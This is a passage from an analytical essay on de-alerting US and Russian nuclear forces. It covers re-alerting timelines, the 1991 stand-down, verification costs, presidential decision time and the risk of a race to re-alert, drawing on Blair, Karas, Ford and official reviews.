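Blair's half-day estimate for resetting the safety switches is based on teams of two maintenance workers and two guards. They identify themselves to the launch centre by telephone, receive the combination for the hatch, and wait an hour for its security plug to open. They then climb down, reset the switch, report back and drive a few miles to the next silo. Blair allows an hour for preparation and the first journey, an hour and a half at each silo and nine minutes for each later drive. With two teams for every ten missiles, each team visits five silos and finishes in just over nine hours.

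That takes 90 teams, or 360 people. With 45 teams, the same job takes about 17 hours. On Blair's timings, the two days that crews needed in 1991 would correspond to only 16 teams working around the clock, and STRATCOM's four days for 580 missiles to about ten. So the three estimates may differ mainly in how many teams their authors expected to be available. (Real teams would also need sleep, so the true numbers would be higher.)

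Opening the hatch takes up two-thirds of the time at each silo. The hatch opens slowly to keep intruders out, and a slower lock would lengthen the launch delay without any change to the missile.

Reloading warheads needs scarcer resources. A crew has to collect the warhead under guard, drive it to the silo, open the heavy door, lift the warhead onto the missile and test the connections. Karas expects installation to be the bottleneck, not transport. If he is right, moving a depot further away would delay the first missile by a day or so but hardly change the time needed to reload the whole force. Buying more installation equipment could shorten that time a great deal.

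In *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, also written at Sandia, Edenburn and Trost (2000) assumed that a Russian crew could reload one of the large SS-18 missiles in 12 hours and that Russia could reload eight a day, the equivalent of four crews working without a break. At that rate, reloading all 154 of the SS-18s that Russia then had would take 19 days. If the United States could reload only one Minuteman a day, reloading its 400 missiles would take 13 months.

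Peacetime work can be slower still. When the air force began retiring its 50 Peacekeeper missiles in 2002, Air Force Magazine reported that each took 15 days and that the service planned to finish about 17 a year. Those crews were dismantling missiles on a relaxed schedule, so their pace is weak evidence of how fast crews could work in an emergency, but it shows how few silos the air force normally opens at once.

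How quickly each country regains warheads also depends on which missiles its crews restore first. An SS-18 can carry ten warheads and a Minuteman now carries one, so a Russian crew that started with the SS-18s could restore ten warheads in the time an American crew restored one.

### The stand-down of 1991

The United States took a large part of its force off alert in one weekend. On Friday 27 September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that all strategic bombers would stand down at once, along with the 450 Minuteman II missiles that a new arms treaty was due to eliminate.

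Strategic Air Command (1991) described the operation in an official history. The defence secretary signed the order on Saturday morning. Ground crews at 12 bases began unloading bombs and cruise missiles from about 40 bombers, while launch crews removed the control panels and codes needed to fire the Minuteman IIs. At 2:59 that afternoon General Lee Butler, the commander, heard that all these weapons were off alert. Over the next two days maintenance crews visited all 450 silos and locked the missiles with safety switches.

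Saturday's work was quick partly because crews did it in the launch centres. If each centre controlled ten missiles, as Minuteman III centres do, crews had to act in 45 places rather than 450. They could presumably have put the panels and codes back quickly too, which is a reason to follow up with the switches.

The episode is better evidence of how fast a force can stand down than of how fast it can return to alert. The Minuteman IIs were due to be retired, and Strategic Air Command still had 450 Minuteman IIIs and 50 Peacekeepers on alert. The command's history gives a re-alerting time only for the bombers, which the command said it could make ready within 24 hours.

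Bush also ordered short-range nuclear weapons off American ships. He did all this without a treaty or arrangements for inspections. He said that opening talks on the artillery shells in Europe "would only perpetuate these systems". On 5 October the Soviet Union announced that it too would remove naval weapons, and that it would keep its bombers off combat alert and store their weapons in depots.

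### Plans that work in stages

Blair arranged his measures so that each would build confidence for the next. The changes to war plans, the silo switches and the submarine inverters could come immediately, and the United States could start alone.

Within one to three years, both countries would separate their warheads from their missiles but keep them close together. The United States would keep Minuteman missiles without warheads in 225 silos and the warheads in 225 neighbouring silos. Eleven submarines would each carry unarmed missiles in 11 tubes and warheads in 11 adjacent tubes, and bomber bases would store another 143 warheads. Scattering the warheads would prevent an attacker from destroying them all with a few weapons. Russia would make comparable changes, leaving each side with a reserve of about 500 warheads.

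Depots would follow after four to six years, under strict conditions. When a country keeps its warheads in a few places, a rival that has hidden even a handful of weapons can threaten the whole stockpile. Blair therefore wants inspectors to account for every warhead, and all five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT to take part. States would also agree on rules for re-alerting, and perhaps on limits to conventional forces. The depots would have to withstand a small nuclear attack.

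Global Zero's proposals have changed over the years. Its 2012 commission wanted every nuclear force to allow 24 to 72 hours for assessing a threat, according to a passage reprinted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). In 2015, through a second commission, Global Zero called on the United States and Russia to drop launch on warning immediately and begin a phased stand-down of their alert forces. A worldwide agreement against high alert would come later, according to The Simons Foundation's *Former Commander of U.S. Nuclear Forces and International Military Experts Call for End to Hair-Trigger Alert*. The group's 2018 plan would de-alert the Minuteman force and phase it out over ten years, cancel the replacement missile, and move the American bombs in Europe to storage in the United States.

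Kristensen and McKinzie would begin by having the United States remove the warheads from two-thirds of its Minuteman missiles and Russia remove them from all its SS-19s, an older silo missile. Presidents would start the process by executive order and turn it into a treaty only after inspectors had gained some experience. Kristensen and McKinzie expect that returning the stored warheads would take days to weeks. That looks optimistic for 300 American missiles compared with Karas's estimate of weeks to months, though it could be right for the first few.

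### Checking, and what it costs

A country that de-alerts its weapons for its own safety does not need anyone to verify the change, but if it wants a rival to follow, the rival will want proof. The table compiles the judgements of Karas, Blair and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

| Measure | How well a rival could check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changed war plans | Hardly at all | No new equipment |
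| Safety switches | With difficulty, though confidence could grow over time | No new equipment |
| Disabled power or guidance | By intrusive inspection, which might miss a backup part | Less than removing warheads |
| Blocked silo doors | By inspection; satellites might mistake a fake rock pile for a real one | Clearing the door for every maintenance visit |
| Removed warheads | Fairly well, by inspecting missiles or monitoring silo doors | Storage, guards and perhaps dummy warheads for testing the missiles |
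| Submarines on modified alert | Not at all | Small |
| Submarines out of range | By having one surface on request | Flying observers to the spot |

Russian analysts have objected to the cost of removing warheads. Vladimir Belous, one of these analysts, estimated that each missile division would need a storage site for 180 to 200 warheads, at several million dollars per site. Karas was not entirely persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to deactivate most of the missiles involved under an arms treaty.

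Edenburn and Trost calculated how likely inspectors would be to catch Russia if it removed the warheads from its 154 SS-18s and then secretly put them back at a rate of eight missiles a day. Ten surprise inspections a year, the number the START treaties allowed, would give slightly less than a 25% chance of catching this before all the missiles were reloaded. Reloading would take only 19 days, in which there would be about half an inspection on average, and an inspector who did arrive might well pick a missile that still had no warheads. For a 90% chance of discovery before Russia had reloaded 30 missiles, the United States would need about 2,000 inspections a year, which would cost roughly $20 million.

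Satellites are less effective because they cannot see into a closed silo and can detect a crew only while it is at work. Reaching the same level of confidence with them would take about 9,000 images a year and cost $46 million. Stationing inspectors permanently at the missile fields would cost $44.9 million. The cheapest continuous method was to fit the silo doors with tamper-resistant sensors that report by satellite, at $3.6 million a year for all 154 silos. At that rate, about $23,000 a silo each year, covering 400 American silos would cost about $9 million a year in 2000 prices. Garwin suggests similar monitoring for his heaps of earth, using sensors that send an authenticated "undisturbed" signal every minute or so.

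Door sensors would not help verify the position of the safety switches, because maintenance workers reach those through a separate hatch. The cheapest and quickest measure to adopt is therefore also one of the hardest to verify. Verification also faces a legal obstacle, because Karas hoped to build on the inspections that the START treaties provided for, and the last of those treaties has expired.

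Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* ranks missiles by how safely a rival could monitor them. Silo missiles are the easiest because their locations are already known. A sensor on a mobile launcher might give away its location, and monitoring a submarine without making it more vulnerable would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. The paper suggests a partial solution in which the rival would name a submarine and the navy would bring it to the surface within a few hours. Observers would fly out to confirm that it was out of range, but would delay reporting its position to give it time to move away.

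Writing for PONARS Eurasia in 2005, Podvig argued that verification "prevents de-alerting from being effective", presumably because a rival who can confirm that missiles are off alert can also watch them return to alert. By that reasoning, hidden measures, such as keeping a submarine on modified alert, are more useful. Blair takes nearly the opposite view, at least for warheads in depots, where he thinks a few undetected weapons could be disastrous.

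## How much decision time de-alerting would add

A 24-hour launch delay makes it impossible to fire before the incoming warheads land, so the missiles' flight time no longer sets the deadline for a decision. The time this adds is not simply 24 hours. There is no deadline if the warning is false, because no warheads land, but in a real attack the deadline depends on how long the forces, the leaders and the communications between them survive.

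### Why a short delay is worse than none

In Blair's timetable, the president must decide by minute 17, because the remaining steps take ten minutes and the first Russian warheads land at minute 27. If a de-alerting measure slowed the launch by five minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 12, which would leave two minutes for the decision instead of seven.

A delay of more than seven minutes would leave the president no time to decide. Even if the president gave the order at minute 10, as soon as the briefing ended, some missiles would still be in their silos when warheads began to land. With a delay of more than 12 minutes, no missile would get out in time, so the president would have no reason to hurry.

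| Added launch delay | Latest order that saves the silo missiles | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Minute 17 | 7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Minute 12 | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | None | No deadline before impact |
| 24 hours | None | No deadline before impact |

A half-hour delay protects against a false warning almost as well as a day-long delay. The extra time is a safeguard in case crews start re-alerting early. Commanders can raise the alert level without a launch order, and crews who began when tension rose could use up a half-hour delay before any warning arrived.

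After a real attack, the leader has to make two decisions: whether to start re-alerting and whether to launch. The leader can go on thinking about the launch while crews prepare the weapons, so the order to start preparing them is the more urgent one:

latest start of re-alerting = survival time − launch delay

Survival time here means the time until the forces, the leaders or the links between them fail, whichever happens first.

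| Launch delay | Survival time after impact | Latest start of re-alerting | Latest launch order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 5 hours after impact | About 6 hours after impact |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours before impact | None, unless re-alerting began before the attack |
| 24 hours | 3 days | 2 days after impact | About 3 days after impact |
| 3 days | 3 days | At once | About 3 days after impact |

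A useful delay is therefore longer than a missile's flight and shorter than the time the command network would survive an attack, which outsiders do not know. If Blair is right that the American network would collapse within minutes or hours, a 24-hour delay could leave the president unable to retaliate. Blair recognised this risk and wanted sturdier command systems as well as missiles that take longer to launch.

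### Four cases

The table assumes a launch delay of 24 hours.

| Case | What the leader can still do | What the leader loses | Whose mistaken launch it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False warning, all forces de-alerted | Wait for explosions and contact the other government | Nothing | Both countries' |
| Real attack, all forces de-alerted | Re-alert the surviving weapons and retaliate a day or more later | Most silo missiles, and any quick strike on the attacker's remaining weapons | Nobody's launch on a false warning, but perhaps a strike on the wrong country |
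| Only silo missiles de-alerted, in both countries | Fire submarine missiles at once or later | The chance to fire silo missiles before they are hit | Both countries' from silos, neither country's from submarines |
| Only the United States de-alerted | Wait, if American; launch within minutes, if Russian | Prompt launch, for the American president | Only the American one |

The time gained is easiest to see in the first case. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former American diplomat who worked on nuclear non-proliferation, explains that de-alerting removes the option to launch until nuclear explosions, or their absence, have shown whether the warning was true. Ford, who is sceptical of de-alerting, also draws on Blair's account of how people judge a warning. Officials go through "judgment cycles", revising their estimate as each new piece of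 evidence arrives. If a deadline cuts the process short, their decision depends heavily on what they expected at the start.

In the earlier crisis example, a satellite warning left a 91% chance that the attack was real. Suppose that officers can then make a fresh check every five minutes, and that a reassuring result is ten times as likely if there is no attack as if there is one. One such result cuts the chance to 50%, two cut it to 9% and three to 1%. A president with seven minutes has time for one check and might fire at 50%, while a president who can wait until minute 30 has time for four. This assumes that the checks are independent, which repeated looks at the same radar are not. By minute 30 the president could also find out whether any warheads had exploded, which is a much better test because a faulty chip that puts missiles on a screen would not cause explosions.

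So the president needs about 13 extra minutes, not 24 hours. The main remaining danger in this case is that the president orders re-alerting as a precaution and the other side sees it.

In the second case, all forces are supposed to be de-alerted, but an attacker has cheated, re-alerted first or never joined the arrangement. The victim's best remaining weapons are submarines at sea. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that submarines can guarantee retaliation without being on alert, as long as enough are hidden at sea. They cite a 2012 Pentagon report to Congress that concluded that even a much larger Russian force would have "little to no effect" on the American ability to retaliate, mainly because of the submarines. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, likewise notes that a president could delay a response because submarine missiles might survive. Both arguments are much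 weaker if orders cannot reach the submarines.

The president would lose some military options. Chambers and colleagues describe three reasons the United States might want to use nuclear weapons quickly: to answer a limited nuclear strike in a regional war, within hours or a few days; to destroy an enemy's weapons before the enemy fires them, within minutes or hours; or to fire its own missiles before they are hit, within minutes. A 24-hour delay rules out firing missiles before they are hit, and usually rules out destroying the enemy's weapons before they are fired. The United States could still respond to a regional strike, but late.

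Chambers and colleagues also point out that a president with too little time might make the opposite mistake and hold back from striking an enemy who was about to fire again, and more people would die as a result. De-alerting makes those deaths more likely, because the president could not strike in time even after becoming certain of the attack.

The delay can still prevent a mistake after a real explosion. Brown and Lewis want a president to confirm "the fact, size, and origins" of an attack before retaliating. A warhead that destroys a port might have come from an unidentified submarine or from a crew acting without orders. A president who has a day to investigate is less likely to retaliate against the wrong country or to answer one warhead with hundreds.

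Britain's submarine on patrol has been at several days' notice to fire since the 1998 defence review. But the review rejected storing the warheads ashore, partly because that would make the force more vulnerable. Ford similarly worries that if American submarine warheads were kept on land, the submarines would have to come into port to load them, and even conventional weapons could destroy the boats there. Storing warheads ashore lengthens the launch delay and shortens the time the force can survive, so it could leave a leader with less time to decide than a milder measure would.

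De-alerting only the silo missiles, the third case, gives up less. These missiles create the deadline, and Chambers and colleagues agree that they are the only American weapons likely to pressure a president to fire before losing them. They also say that the United States would lose less by riding out an attack on the silos now that each missile carries a single warhead. If the missiles could not be launched before impact, American plans could no longer require submarines to fire with them in the first half-hour.

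A president who believed a false warning would have less reason to hurry, but could still order a launch from the four or five submarines on hard alert, which together carry some 360 to 450 warheads. One reason to hurry would remain, because slowing the silo missiles would not protect the president from a missile aimed at Washington. Chambers and colleagues also think Russia, which relies heavily on its land-based missiles, would be unlikely to accept an agreement that covered only those.

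In the last case, one country de-alerts alone. If the United States de-alerted everything and Russia nothing, an American false alarm could no longer start a war, but a Russian one could. The Russian false alarm may be the greater danger. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, a bipartisan commission told Congress in 2009 that it was "even more concerned" about a hasty, mistaken launch by a Russian president than by an American one.

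If Russia could verify that American missiles had been de-alerted, that knowledge could still help a Russian officer judge a warning. In the crisis example, the officer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that an attack is coming, and a satellite warning raises the chance to 91%. If the officer knew that American missiles needed a day to be made ready, the starting odds might be 1 to 1,000 (the tenfold change is invented for illustration), and the same warning would raise the chance to only 50%. The benefit would depend on which weapons the United States de-alerted. In January 1995 Russian radar mistook a research rocket for a submarine-launched missile, and de-alerting the missiles in Montana's silos would not have made a submarine launch any less plausible.

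Chambers and colleagues doubt that reassurance would change much. They find little evidence that Russia or China fears an American surprise attack, since both keep most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrisons and ports in peacetime. That is a fair point about calm periods, but their fears could be quite different in a crisis.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) hoped that an American decision to de-alert would also persuade China not to put its missiles on alert. China has since built silo fields and practised firing before enemy missiles arrive, so an American decision would probably influence it less now.

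### Does a ready missile give the president more time?

Some defenders of the alert force argue that prompt missiles give the president more time to decide. In July 2012 Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official and adviser to STRATCOM (not the Payne who ran the wargames between language models), testified to a congressional committee about a proposal from General Cartwright's group to abolish the American ICBMs. He called the ICBM a "withheld weapon" and said that it "gives the President the most time to consider options because it is prompt".

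His reasoning fits the formula for decision time, because a missile that leaves two minutes after the order lets the president think until shortly before it must launch, while a slower missile would need an earlier order. A reply to Global Zero in the online magazine War on the Rocks adds that, with ICBMs on alert, the president can launch all, some or none of them before the enemy's weapons arrive.

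Cartwright's group reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the alert forces and the fast command system behind them "impose a severe constraint on presidential deliberation and choice". Cartwright defended these forces when he commanded them but changed his position after he retired.

In theory, Payne has the better argument. A president with a ready missile has every option that a president with a slow one has, including waiting, and can also fire at minute 17. But waiting past minute 17 risks losing 400 silo missiles, and that risk makes minute 17 a deadline. De-alerting would leave the risk unchanged but commit the country to accepting it in advance, so that nobody would have to weigh it against the chance of a false alarm during a one-minute briefing.

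Whether that is an improvement depends on how presidents and their staff behave under pressure. A president who could calmly let the deadline pass would gain nothing from de-alerting. Blair reports that stand-ins for the president feel "jammed" in exercises, which suggests that a real president might find this hard. The Carnegie Endowment (2019), an American research institute, also thinks the time pressure of responding under attack "could easily backfire catastrophically". This evidence supports Cartwright more than Payne, though none of it measures how presidents would behave.

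In *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* (2010), Ford writes that supporters and opponents of de-alerting are "really just talking about different relevant time horizons". Supporters count the minutes between a warning and the first explosion, while opponents count the days or weeks of a crisis before a leader has to do something that looks like preparation for an attack. A leader whose missiles are always ready need not do anything visible, but one whose missiles take a week to prepare may feel forced to start preparing them early.

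The longer re-alerting takes, the earlier a leader must decide to begin it. Suppose a leader fears that war will break out in ten days and wants the missiles ready by then. If re-alerting takes a day, diplomats have nine days before it must begin. If it takes a week, they have three, and if it takes a month, the missiles cannot be ready in time. The British government made this argument in 1998, saying that taking warheads off its missiles could force "earlier and hastier decision making" as a situation worsened.

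This objection is good against delays of weeks or months but much weaker against a delay of a few hours, which leaves the diplomats nearly all of their ten days and still removes the deadline of minute 17. It also assumes that the leader wants the missiles ready before war starts, but early readiness matters less if the missiles can survive an attack and be prepared afterwards.

Ford would instead give leaders time to decide after the warheads land. He would keep the ability to launch on warning but make leaders less tempted to use it, by ensuring that they could survive an attack and still command their forces. He calls this time "effective decision time" because it counts only if a leader can still act when it ends.

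### Gaining time without slowing the missiles

Several proposals follow the same logic as Ford's. The estimates in this table apply Blair's timetable, so they are rough.

| Change | Time it could add | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for retaliation after days | Days, if forces and links survive | The country's own leader |
| Smaller role for launch under attack | None directly; it depends on what replaces it | The country's own leader |
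| Command posts and links that survive | Hours or days after impact | The country's own leader |
| Submarines patrolling farther from their targets | Up to about 10 minutes | The rival leader |
| Advisers on call before the warning | Up to 5 minutes | The country's own leader |
| Faster detection of launches | Up to 1 minute | The country's own leader |

Brown and Lewis contrast "putting time on the clock" with "lengthening the fuse". They warn that slowing the weapons without changing the strategy could increase the pressure on a president. Under their proposal, the president would tell the military to stop planning for a prompt response and to prepare options for forces withheld "for days or longer". Crews and commanders would practise for that delay, and planners would have to be able to draw up new options to fit the attack. Some forces could stay on alert, and submarines would be kept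 at sea to give the president time to confirm what had happened.

This plan would cost far less than new weapons, and it addresses the habits that Blair blames for hurrying presidents. But the missiles could still launch within minutes, so a frightened president could ignore the plan. A later president could also cancel it without anyone outside the government noticing.

The Obama administration took a smaller step in the same direction. In its 2013 guidance, it told the Pentagon to "examine further options to reduce the role" of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. This did not commit the Pentagon to adopting any of those options. Brown and Lewis thought that this and the administration's other measures might "make a small difference at the margins".

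Plans for delayed retaliation are of little use if an attack destroys the command system first. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, admitted in 1983 that earlier American analysis had been "blind to command and control". Ford reports Blair's estimate that, in the early 1970s, at least twice as many weapons could have survived an attack as could still have been commanded afterwards. The Pentagon tried to fix this in the 1980s, but Blair thinks it never created a credible option to ride out an attack before retaliating.

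Part of the difficulty was that the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than the United States could protect its command posts. The US Navy planned a buried network called Sanguine for sending orders to submerged submarines, but cancelled it when it seemed unlikely to survive an all-out attack. Ford argued in 2010 that smaller arsenals had made the task more realistic. The main American war plan had reportedly gone from about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 to 2,500 Russian targets in 1995, and a treaty was about to limit each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. That treaty expired in February 2026, so the reductions he relied on may not last.

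Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes of decision time, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They see more promise in detecting preparations for an attack, through signs such as unusual missile movements or intercepted orders. If advisers were already on the line when the first missile launched, the president would gain the five minutes that officers now need to convene the call. They argue that a false alarm about preparations would do limited harm because it would start only planning. However, it could make leaders more inclined to believe the next warning.

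Keeping missile submarines farther from an adversary's coast is an unusual measure because it gives the extra decision time to the adversary. On Blair's timetable, a missile fired from near the coast leaves an American president no time to decide. If Russian submarines stayed far enough away for the flight to last 30 minutes, the president would have about ten minutes. American submarines could give a Russian leader more time in the same way, which would also benefit Americans, since they would be the victims if that leader launched by mistake. But no navy can easily prove where its submarines are without exposing them, and staying away from a coast reduces the area in which they can hide.

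Governments can also make false alarms easier to resolve. The United States and Russia have had linked communication centres since 1987, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 American officials used theirs to tell Moscow that the sudden US alert was not directed at Russia. In 2000 the two countries' presidents agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint centre for sharing data from both warning systems, but arguments over legal liability and other practical problems held it up for years. Brown and Lewis report that the Obama administration tried to revive the idea with little success.

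Ford adds missile defence to the list. A country that can shoot down a few missiles has less reason to respond to a warning of a few missiles, such as the five that Petrov's computer reported. Such a defence would not have helped with the warning of 1,400 missiles on American screens in 1979. Ford concedes that a much larger defence could tempt a country to strike first.

Some engineers have proposed fitting missiles with a radio-controlled device that would let a leader destroy them in flight. This would give a president who had launched by mistake up to half an hour to undo it. But the other side would probably have seen the missiles by then and might already have fired back. An enemy who stole the code could also destroy missiles launched in a real retaliation.

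### What American guidance asks for now

The 2013 instruction may no longer be in force. The latest public summary of the guidance is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), which accompanied new classified instructions from Joe Biden. Mount and Kristensen (2024), in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, count the new guidance as the third revision since 2013. According to the Arms Control Association, the report largely follows the Biden administration's 2022 posture review but warns that the United States may need more deployed weapons in the coming years.

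Administrations of both parties have said for decades that they do not rely on launching under attack, according to Chambers and colleagues, and all of them have kept the ability to do so. That position probably remained in place in 2024, but it is harder to tell whether the aim of further reducing the role of launch under attack did.

The Trump administration is now writing its own nuclear strategy, and outsiders may never see it. *Pentagon's secret plan* (nuclear-news, 2026), a repost of a critical opinion piece by Joe Cirincione, quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying that the review "is not designed to be a public-facing review". Cirincione expects the review to call for new battlefield weapons. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes Colby as saying that the Pentagon is increasing the nuclear "options available to the President".

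Giving a president more options does not add time to decide. Brown and Lewis also wanted a president to have more choices, but ones that would be ready for use after days of waiting. An option for a small, fast strike in a regional war would not remove the deadline of minute 17, and a longer list of options takes longer to explain in a one-minute briefing.

### Who uses the time

De-alerting would add time before a launch but would not require anyone to use it. A country could delay all its missiles by a day and then let a computer decide whether to fire them. A rule requiring a human decision does not guarantee time to deliberate, since a president who approves a launch after seven hurried minutes has complied with it.

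If launches required human authorisation and weapons were de-alerted, a leader would first order re-alerting and then, hours later, decide whether to launch. Most of the promises that governments have made cover only the decision to launch. The Biden–Xi statement, for example, covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a computer program that started re-alerting by itself would not violate it, even though a rival might take the preparations for the start of an attack. The Western promise of 2022 is broader, and would cover re-alerting if that counts as an action critical to carrying out the president's decision.

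The added hours would make some existing proposals practical. A president could consult all five officials on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's list, even when responding to an attack. Warning officers could recheck the raw data, and a dissenting officer could have an hour with the president instead of a few seconds. Re-alerting also requires many people. Blair's plan would send 360 people to reset the silo switches, and any of them might hear that nothing had exploded and question why the work was continuing.

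People can waste extra decision time. Chambers and colleagues list groupthink, information overload and cognitive biases among the causes of bad nuclear decisions, and say that relieving time pressure "is not an end in itself". The false report about the Chinese ship passed through several people before anyone checked it, even though none of them faced an incoming missile. A leader with 24 hours and one faulty source could spend all that time choosing targets without checking the source.

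Legislators could guard against this by specifying in the rule what must happen during the delay. They could require officers to confirm a nuclear explosion with instruments not involved in the original warning, and require the president to try to reach the other government. They could also make re-alerting stop automatically if the expected explosions do not occur, so that continuing would require a new human decision.

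## Whether de-alerted forces would race to return to alert

De-alerting gives leaders more time to decide only while it lasts, and its opponents doubt that weapons would stay off alert in a crisis. They argue that each government would fear the other was secretly preparing its missiles, so both would hurry to prepare their own. Whichever finished first would have a reason to strike before the other was ready.

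### How a race could start

In a serious crisis, two governments with de-alerted missiles could race to return them to alert. If one sends crews to its silos, perhaps only as a precaution, the other cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack, and cannot launch its own missiles until its crews have done the same. If it then sends them out, this seems to confirm the first government's fears. Thomas Schelling called this problem "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

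The danger depends partly on how long one side's missiles are ready while the other's are not. If a government starts re-alerting as soon as it notices that its rival has started:

time exposed = delay in noticing + own re-alerting time − rival's re-alerting time

| Delay in noticing | Own re-alerting time | Rival's re-alerting time | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
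| None | 72 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | None (the rival is exposed for 42 hours) |

The rival can exploit that time only if its ready warheads could destroy most of the weapons that are not ready.

Bailey and Barish (1998) made perhaps the fullest case against de-alerting in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, written for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They point out that an attacker could gain an advantage by hiding some weapons, keeping others on alert that it had promised to stand down, or practising a quick return to alert. They also expect countries to compete in peacetime, rehearsing re-alerting and cutting corners on safety to become faster than their rivals. A country that never rehearsed would be slow and clumsy in a crisis. Inspectors might not help much, because a government in a crisis would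 probably see them as enemy agents and restrict them just when its rival most needed their reports.

Bailey and Barish also worry that the United States might not race at all. A president who knew that re-alerting would look provocative might hold back and leave the missiles exposed. They quote Senator Bob Smith, who thought de-alerting should therefore count as "a permanent act of disarmament". They consider both racing and holding back dangerous, but either is dangerous only if a rival is willing to start a nuclear war because of a temporary advantage.

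The size of that advantage depends on how the forces are de-alerted. In *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, Deaile and Mauroni (2015) calculated that an attacker would need more than 500 weapons to destroy the American ICBM force, which then had 450 silos and 45 launch centres. They argued that if the ICBMs were off-line and the submarines' warheads were not on their missiles, a few weapons could wipe out the American arsenal by hitting three bomber bases and two submarine bases. That seems right only if the ICBM warheads are also at those bases. Missiles that crews have switched off are still in 450 silos, and an attacker who ignored them would give the crews time to switch them back on.

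### What governments have said

American officials raised the objection before the Cold War ended. In 1989 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that loading nuclear weapons back onto ships when tensions were rising could send "an unintended and possibly exaggerated signal". He still oversaw the removal of the weapons from the ships two years later. Kristensen and McKinzie, who describe this episode, find the same worry in a series of official reviews.

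Britain's 1998 defence review rejected proposals to end continuous submarine patrols, because sending a submarine to sea during a crisis could worsen it. In October that year the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that further American de-alerting without Russia would be counterproductive. It wanted the United States to negotiate mutual steps first, and it wanted the National Security Council to demand an "in-depth, convincing rationale" for each measure.

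Ted Warner, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress in April 1999 that many de-alerting measures were impossible to verify and so would not reassure anyone. Those that a rival could verify, such as removing warheads, were dangerous in a crisis, he said, because re-alerting "could very easily set off a dangerous chain of events". In its 2010 posture review, the Obama administration considered lowering the readiness of ICBMs and keeping fewer submarines at sea, but decided against both because an adversary would have an incentive "to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

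Outsiders cannot check the analysis behind these conclusions, because the governments have not published it. Kristensen and McKinzie reviewed many studies and found that almost none analysed the crisis that opponents of de-alerting fear. As far as they could tell, the studies that did were secret. They also found no sign that Russia wanted to lower its alert levels. US military opinion was less uniform than the official reviews suggest. Eugene Habiger, a former STRATCOM commander, argued after he retired that the risks of re-alerting did not rule out de-alerting and that the decision was political.

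Most other governments want lower readiness. In 2007 the UN General Assembly called for it on the grounds that high readiness makes nuclear use more likely, including unintentional or accidental use (UN News, *General Assembly seeks to minimize threat posed by nuclear weapons*, 2007). The United States, Britain and France voted against the draft in committee, while China abstained and Russia did not vote. The Jerusalem Post's *UN c'tee* quotes the British ambassador, John Duncan, as saying that "a lot of de-alerting has been done" and that the number of weapons and their spread to other countries were more pressing. Britain's 1998 defence review had raised a different concern, that de-alerted forces might race to return to alert.

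Support for the UN General Assembly's resolution *Decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems* grew between 2010 and 2020. The 2010 resolution passed by 157 votes to 3, with 22 abstentions, and the 2020 resolution of the same title passed by 176 to 5, with four abstentions. The sponsors seem to have won over most of the countries that used to abstain, but not the firm opponents.

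Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists no resolution with that title. That year the Assembly adopted *Reducing nuclear danger*, an Indian proposal that also urges de-alerting, by 124 votes to 50 with 11 abstentions. It may attract more opposition because it also asks states to review their nuclear doctrines. Nearly all the governments that voted for these resolutions have no missiles to re-alert.

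### Karas's criteria

Karas took the objection seriously without treating it as decisive. He thought that any plan for de-alerting should come with a plan for re-alerting, and he listed criteria for judging one. Two of them concern the race directly:

- Re-alerting should take both sides about the same time. Neither should be able to gain the ability to strike, with nuclear or conventional weapons, before the other can re-alert.
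- Both sides should keep enough weapons that could survive an attack. American bombers became easier to destroy when they came off alert in 1991, but the submarines at sea meant that nobody seriously doubted the American ability to retaliate.

Equal re-alerting times are hard to arrange because the two forces differ. If each country needs a week to restore its whole force, one might still have its most dangerous missiles ready on the first day. Karas particularly feared that weapons able to destroy silos would return to alert faster than the missiles in those silos.

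He also wanted the measures to let a rival see that the weapons were off alert, to cost little enough for Russia to take part, and not to delay treaties to reduce arsenals. Separating warheads from missiles should not make the warheads easier to steal. When he applied the criteria strictly, he found no measure that convincingly met them.

How much it matters that one side could re-alert faster than the other depends on what a person thinks deters an attack. Blair thought that Russia would gain no significant advantage by re-alerting first, because enough American weapons would survive to retaliate. On that view unequal times hardly matter, but they matter a great deal to someone who thinks deterrence requires matching the rival's forces or being able to destroy them.

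Karas also saw how a delay could calm a crisis. He compared the two countries to gunslingers quarrelling over a card game. If they are wearing their guns, each may feel he has to draw first, but if they have left them with the barman, they have time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for while they go to fetch them. But if the delay made nuclear war seem further off, a conventional attack could seem safer, or a government might seize territory quickly before its rival's nuclear threats became credible.

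De-alerting also could not be relied on during an international crisis. Karas thought that this was when a false warning was most likely to start a war, and that governments might already have re-alerted their weapons by then.

### The case that a race would not pay

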